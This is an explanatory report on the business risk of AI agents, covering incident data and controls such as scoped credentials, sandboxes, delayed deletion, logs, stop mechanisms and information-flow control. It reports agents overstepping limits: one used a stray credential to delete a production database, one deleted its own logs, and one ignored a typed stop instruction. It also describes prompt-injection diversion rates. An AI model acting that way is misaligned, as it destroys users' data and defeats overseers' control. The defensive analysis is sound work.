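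Dramatic, English-language cases that affect consumers are the most likely to be reported. A database deleted in nine seconds makes a good news story. But a refund agent that wrongly refuses one customer in 50 may never appear in the news, even if it costs customers more in total, because each customer sees only one refusal.

Companies also have little reason to publicise their own accidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that American listed companies disclosed to investors. When a company's filings didn't mention the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost nothing or the company had kept the cost quiet.

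### Counting incidents against use

Trout and colleagues made the most direct attempt to compare incidents with use. Their incident index combines public incidents, lawsuits and developers' reports of misuse, and their use index combines measures such as active users and spending on models. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents nearly quadrupled while use grew about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. As in the invented example, the risk from each use fell but total harm rose.

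The result holds when any single data source is removed, but it is weak evidence about companies' agents because most of the incidents and much of the use involve consumer chatbots. The trend is also based on three yearly figures, and the same decline would appear if people had become less likely to report routine accidents. The company that did the analysis also insures AI agents, so it benefits if they look insurable.

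Studies of real sessions at least cover a known number of sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of these episodes, the developer lost time or trust, but the system suffered no irreversible damage. However, this method finds only the errors that developers noticed, so it would miss an agent that quietly corrupted a file.

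According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of sessions over five months, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 failures from GitHub issue trackers and found that the most consequential ones happened during ordinary work, not misuse. That supports taking accidents seriously, but issue trackers don't record the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

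### Where the popular figures come from

Gartner (2025) made the widely repeated forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, but its announcement gives no method. The announcement mentions a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, none of whom reported or predicted a cancellation. Respondents were asked how much their organisations had invested in agents, and 19% said they had made significant investments and 42% conservative ones.

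Gartner expects companies to cancel projects because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. A company that cancels for any of these reasons may be avoiding a loss, so even if the forecast proves correct, it won't measure how much harm agents do.

Two other Gartner figures are easy to confuse with this one. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted adoption, saying that 40% of business applications would include agents by the end of 2026. In October, Gartner (2025) reported that 45% of surveyed marketing technology leaders with agents in pilots or production said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. That figure is a share of respondents, so it doesn't show that 45% of agents fail.

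The evidence is even weaker for the claim that 78% of leaders think AI is outpacing their ability to manage its risks. IBTimes UK's *Agentic AI Needs an 'Adult in the Room'* (2026) attributes the claim to the consulting firm EY but doesn't give the question asked or the number of people who answered. The article uses the claim to argue for controls on agents, but the claim is about AI in general.

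Trout and colleagues draw on two surveys to argue that insurers underestimate the risk. Nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses surveyed by Deloitte said they had a mature way to govern autonomous agents. However, a company can manage its AI adequately without a mature system for agents, particularly if it has few of them. Insurers may also have chosen to insure better-run companies, although Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

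### Comparing agents with people

An agent's errors add to a company's exposure only if they cost more than the errors of whoever would otherwise do the work. People also delete the wrong files, misread policies and approve fraudulent payments. A fair comparison would give agents and people the same tasks and permissions, then count each group's harmful mistakes per completed task. No published study seems to have made this comparison for ordinary office work.

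*UI-CUBE* (2025) tested people on tasks in business software. They completed 90% to 100% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones, some of which took more than 150 steps. The participants had never used the applications, so trained staff would probably do better. These completion rates also don't measure harm, since someone who gives up halfway may do less damage than someone who updates the wrong record.

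*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes in more detail how the two kinds of error differ, based on three experiments in which one person worked with a team of agents. The person's errors were mostly slips, such as misreading the status of the work. Once, the person said no data had been collected, and the lead agent corrected this after checking the files. The agents were good at finding faults in code and logs, while the person was better at noticing results that made no scientific sense.

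This suggests a company may lose something by removing either one, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes overall. But the study involved a single person in a specialised laboratory, and it doesn't give error rates that would apply to a finance department.

How much an agent's larger workload adds to exposure depends on whether the company would have done that work anyway. Suppose an agent makes half as many mistakes per task as a clerk and does the work of ten clerks. If the company would otherwise have hired nine more clerks, the agent halves the total number of mistakes. If the company would otherwise have left the extra work undone, all of the agent's mistakes on that work are new.

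### What a company can measure itself

A company can get three of the four numbers in the model fairly easily. Its logs show how many actions its agents take, planted errors show what share its checks stop, and its accounts show what past accidents cost. The fourth number, how often an agent attempts something harmful, is much harder to estimate.

If one action in 10,000 is harmful, an auditor who examines 1,000 random actions has a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would have to examine about 30,000 random actions and find none that were harmful. At 30 seconds each, that would take 250 hours, and the company might have changed its model before the audit was finished.

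Trout and colleagues recommend simulations to fill this gap. Tests under normal conditions estimate how often an agent fails, and deliberate attempts to break it show how bad a failure could be. These tests measure the current agent, whereas last year's losses may come from one the company no longer uses. But a test designer has to think of the right situations, and the replicated incidents show how much can depend on a single situation.

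Blocked actions are another source of evidence. A reviewer that stops 89% of harmful actions blocks about eight for every one it misses, so a company could see from the blocked attempts that an agent is getting worse before it causes a serious loss. Someone would need to separate the harmful attempts from false alarms. The actions a reviewer misses may also be quite different from the ones it catches.

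## Which controls reduce exposure without a person approving every action?

A company can prevent many of its agents' worst mistakes, and undo others, without asking anyone to approve each action. The most useful controls limit what an agent can access and give people time to reverse what it does. A few decisions still need a person, because these controls can't entirely replace judgement. For example, an agent with permission to pay refunds can also pay ones it shouldn't.

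These controls work best outside the model. After losing the PocketOS database, Crane concluded that written instructions only advise an agent, and that the systems it connects to have to enforce the limits. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), similarly argues for treating a model like a powerful employee who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. Nadella would give the model an identity, limit its privileges, log its activity and contain it.

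### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A narrow credential stops an agent from doing things its job does not require. Crane wants companies to be able to limit each credential by the action it allows, the environment it works in and the resource it opens. Railway offers a connector for agents that doesn't store a credential on the user's machine. According to Abdelwahab, the user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach. The agent then gets a short-lived credential and a fixed set of tools. An agent could still misuse one of those tools, or find an old credential in a file and bypass the connector, much as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

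Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them. The attacker who stole Drift's credentials exported customer data for at least ten days. If the credentials had expired after an hour, the exports would have ended sooner, unless the attacker could also renew them. Google Cloud goes further by tying an agent's credential to the environment where the agent runs, so a stolen copy does not work elsewhere.

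The main drawback of narrow, short-lived credentials is the staff time they take. Somebody has to work out which permissions each job needs, and the agent stops when one is missing. An overnight run also needs a service that renews its credentials. If this is too much trouble, staff will probably issue a broad credential instead.

### Separate systems and isolated environments

Keeping test and production systems separate prevents a mistake in one from reaching the other, but only if the agent's credentials for one don't work in the other. PocketOS's agent was working in a staging environment when it found a credential that also gave access to production.

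A realistic test copy costs money to run and keep up to date. If the company fills it with real customer records, those records can also leak from the copy. Invented records avoid this problem but may not reveal mistakes that happen only with messy real data.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files an agent can open and which network addresses it can contact. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both restrictions. An agent with an open network connection can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can alter system files may be able to restore its own network access.

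*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes applying the same idea to a whole application. The company writes one specification that lists the agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and what each may do. Separate software enforces it, so the limits do not depend on the agents complying with them. The paper's prototype shows that selected parts of this design can run, but not that they reduce losses.

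Isolation also blocks useful work. A coding agent without internet access cannot install a package or check current documentation, so companies add exceptions, and each exception is a possible route out of the isolated environment. An agent whose job is to change a live system cannot be fully isolated from that system.

### Delayed deletion and independent backups

Delaying a deletion leaves time to reverse it. Railway's 48-hour delay now covers backups as well as data, according to Abdelwahab. But if an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, someone has to notice by Sunday evening or the loss becomes permanent.

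The delay does not protect against overwriting either, such as an agent setting every price in a shop to zero. To recover overwritten data, the company needs an independent backup, meaning one that the agent's credentials cannot reach and that no single fault can destroy along with the original. With an independent nightly backup, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings instead of restarting from a three-month-old copy.

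Both controls add storage costs. They also add compliance work, because a backup may still contain records that a customer has asked the company to erase. Neither control can recall an email, recover leaked data or reliably reverse a payment.

### Complete logs and a stop that works mid-task

Logs help a company notice a mistake, repair the damage and prove who approved what, though they rarely prevent the first mistake. A complete log covers every tool call and its result, not just the final decision, and the agent must not be able to edit it. The OpenAI agent that reportedly spent $78,000 on an interface check also deleted most of its own logs.

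Garner Health's platform engineering manager told Vorwerck that letting all staff build their own automated workflows without such records would be "very dangerous". The company is more confident because it can see what its agents do and has made most workflows fairly standard.

A stop control has to work even if the agent ignores instructions. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team admitted there was a critical bug. A typed instruction is just more text for the model to process, whereas a reliable stop ends the agent's process or cancels its credential, and does the same for helper agents and queued jobs.

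*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's seven rules for running models inside companies include an emergency stop. A company can first slow the agent down or pause it, then cut off its access, and end the run only if that fails. A spending limit stops the agent automatically. A sudden stop can leave work half finished, and a manual stop can't happen until someone notices the problem.

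### The controls applied to PocketOS and AWS

The PocketOS agent could cause the loss because it had a stored credential and the authority to delete a volume, and the hosting system deleted the volume immediately. Changing any one of these conditions would have prevented the loss or made it easy to reverse.

For the disputed AWS outage, the table follows the Financial Times's account, which Reuters summarised: Amazon's agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live environment.

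| Control | PocketOS | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Credential limited to certain actions | Prevents it: a credential for web domains could not delete a volume | Prevents it, unless the job really needed permission to delete |
| Short-lived credential | Probably prevents it: the stored credential would have expired | No difference: the engineers were using the role at the time |
| Separate test and production systems | Prevents it, if no credential within the agent's reach opens production | May help: a trial on a copy might have revealed the plan to delete |
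| Isolated environment | Prevents it, if it blocks the unrelated file or the connection to Railway | Little difference: the agent had permission to change the live system |
| Delayed deletion | Makes it quick to reverse | Could shorten the outage, if the delay covers whole environments |
| Independent backup | Does not prevent it, but limits the lost data | Little difference: the reported harm was an interruption |
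| Complete logs | Do not prevent it | Do not prevent it, but could settle whether anyone approved the deletion |
| Manual stop | No difference: one request did the damage in nine seconds | Could help only if somebody saw the deletion coming |

Limiting the actions a credential allows is the only control that could have prevented both events. It would have worked whether an agent, a person or a thief used the credential. Logs and manual stops do little against a single fast action but help more when an agent repeats a mistake for hours.

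### Information-flow control

Permissions limit what an agent can do at any time. Information-flow control also takes account of where the agent's information came from. Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft use it to decide when an agent needs a person's approval:

1. Software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it.
2. Anything the agent makes from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.
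3. Before each consequential tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. The agent may act if only trusted data has influenced its decision. It may also send data if every recipient has permission to read it.
4. If the call complies, it runs without a prompt. If not, the software blocks it or asks a person.

One untrusted email could make everything the agent does afterwards untrusted. To avoid this, the software gives the agent a placeholder instead of the email's text. The agent can pass the placeholder to a tool, or ask a separate, isolated model to extract something from the text.

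Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent that takes these rules into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a source instead of approving each action. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and avoid ten separate prompts.

Their first measure is the total number of human interventions on the tasks an agent completes. The second is the share of all tasks it completes with no more than a given number of interventions each. They tested several designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. With GPT-5, the averages over five runs were:

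| Design | Interventions on completed tasks | Completed with none | Completed with at most one | Completed with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Basic information-flow control | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% | 72.3% |
| FIDES, an earlier design with placeholders | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

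Prudentia needed 86% fewer interventions than the agent that asked about every consequential action, and it completed slightly more tasks. The benefit depended on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia cut interventions from 59.4 to 23.8, but task completion fell from 72.2% to 61.4%. FIDES needed only 7.8 interventions with GPT-4o, partly because it completed 56.3% of the tasks and the intervention count ignores failures. Comparing these controls therefore requires both the intervention count and the completion rate.

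Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval, but they didn't have real people answer the prompts. They assumed that a person would allow the legitimate actions and stop the attacks. The results therefore show how many prompts the method avoids, but not how well people would answer the rest.

In a second test of 84 cases on simulated websites, attackers diverted an unprotected agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no interventions. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading untrusted text.

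The refund agent is harder to secure because its decision depends on what a customer wrote. If it read the complaint directly, every refund would need approval. The retailer could instead have an isolated model read the complaint and choose a reason from a fixed list, with the amount and payment details taken from the retailer's own order records. An attacker might still get a refund by giving a false reason, but could not change the amount or redirect the money.

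The method's guarantee covers only prompt injection, and it assumes that the labels and policies are correct and the tools are trustworthy. It would not stop malicious instructions in a connector's own description. It also would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent made its mistake while working with the company's own files. Endorsement also makes each human decision matter more, because a user who wrongly endorses an email could let all ten of its instructions through.

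### Where to keep human decisions

People's attention is most useful where a mistake would be both costly and hard to reverse. The refund retailer could sort its agents' actions like this:

| | Small possible loss | Large possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Tagging a complaint: the agent acts, and staff check a sample | Changing prices across the shop: the agent acts within set limits, and an alert gives staff time to undo it |
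| Hard to reverse | Paying a £20 refund: an automatic reviewer checks it, under a daily limit | Deleting customer records or paying a large claim: a person approves, or the agent has no permission at all |

One mistaken email may not matter, but the same mistake in 10,000 emails could, so the retailer should classify the whole batch as well as each message. Unusual actions should also trigger an approval prompt, even when they seem minor, because they may be the first sign of an attack or a misunderstanding.

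Companies have already built systems that involve a person only in sensitive actions. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Before adopting Anthropic's automatic reviewer, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack, Vorwerck reports. If the remaining 10% went to people, an overnight run of 420 actions would still produce 42 prompts, so even a good filter may need a narrower definition of "sensitive".

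An agent must not be able to answer its own confirmation prompt. If a system requires typing "DELETE" to remove a database, the agent can type it. Crane suggests confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message. The software, rather than the agent, should also trigger the confirmation, because an agent that has mistaken a production database for a test copy will have no reason to request it.

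### Widening autonomy on evidence

A company can give an agent more freedom as it proves reliable, one type of action at a time. If staff check 300 random decisions about small refunds and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1%. That may be good enough when a mistake costs £20 and a daily limit applies.

The same approach is impractical for rare disasters, because the company would probably replace the model before it had checked enough actions. For actions that could cause such disasters, narrower permissions and delayed deletion are a better basis for autonomy than a good record.

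The record also has to show what the agent did before anyone corrected it. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calls it "masking" when only the corrected work is visible. In one example from the paper, an agent is right about 67% of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so the finished work is right 90% of the time. A company that saw only the finished work might remove the reviewer and find that a third of the results were wrong. The retailer can avoid this by saving each refund the agent proposes before a clerk edits it.

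Partial review may not raise a weak agent's work to an acceptable standard. By Azevedo's formula, if an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of the errors they see, they must check at least 85% of its work to raise quality to 80%. These results come from theory and simulations, so the exact figures may not fit a real office, but the advice to judge uncorrected work does not depend on them.

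Companies should also be able to withdraw an agent's greater autonomy easily. A new model, tool or set of instructions can make the agent's past record misleading, so the company should go back to checking its work more closely until it has new evidence of how the agent performs.

### Automatic review, human control or access management

Supporters of automatic review by default argue that people cannot read hundreds of prompts carefully. Anthropic's experiment supports this argument for plainly dangerous commands, although its automatic reviewer did much worse on vague requests. Anthropic's featured customers combine the reviewer with other controls. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, and that Gusto sends its agents' connections through a separate program that restricts the agents' tools.

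Nadella accepts that companies should use models to test and check one another, but warns that this can leave them with "nested black boxes". An automatic reviewer fits that description if nobody can tell why it allowed an action. This is a good reason to add fixed limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, but a weaker reason to restore human approval everywhere, since a tired person's decisions may be just as hard to explain.

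Microsoft wants to build human control into the model's behaviour too. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026 to guide its models from 2027. The code covers Microsoft's in-house AI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). It ranks human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

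That priority addresses overreach directly. An agent that followed it would probably have reported the credential mismatch at PocketOS instead of searching for a way past it. Following it also leaves more work unfinished, sometimes because of an obstacle that was only a technical fault. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would follow it. A model that did follow it could still be mistaken about which system it was changing.

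Amazon takes the third view, that ordinary access management is the real issue. The table above largely supports this view, because narrower permissions could have prevented both accidents. But access rules cannot block bad uses of a permission while allowing good ones. Amazon's own response to the outage included human peer review for production access. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Amazon did not explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

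A company can combine the three positions by narrowing its agents' permissions, letting an automatic reviewer handle most of the remaining actions, and reserving human approval for large, irreversible ones. The three companies disagree mainly over how many actions need human approval. All three sell agents or the tools for managing them, so none is neutral.

### Trade-offs among the three exposures

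More complete logs help with investigations, but the personal data in them is both a security and a compliance risk. Google's guidance on agents warns that logs need their own protection for this reason. The retailer could record that its agent opened order 4417 without copying the customer's details into the log. But if somebody later changed the order, the retailer might be unable to show what the agent had read. There seems to be no good measurement of how much risk extra logging adds, so a company has to judge this from the data its agents handle.

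Better protection can also increase token costs. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Prudentia cost about 4 to 10 times as much per task as basic information-flow control, an extra 3 to 5 cents. If an approval takes 60 cents' worth of a person's time, the extra spending pays for itself when it removes one approval in every eleven tasks. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, and a long coding job would cost far more than their short test tasks.

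Cheaper models may be easier to hijack, but the evidence is mixed. In the simulated-website test, attackers diverted an unprotected agent running OpenAI's small o3-mini in 15% of cases on one site and 61% on the other, compared with 29% and 36% for the larger o1. Across both sites, the rates were about 35% for o3-mini and 32% for o1, too small a difference to mean much with 84 cases each. These models are all old, and the NIST test described earlier found much larger gaps between developers. A company considering a cheaper model should test it against attacks on its own tools, because price is a poor guide to how well it will resist them.
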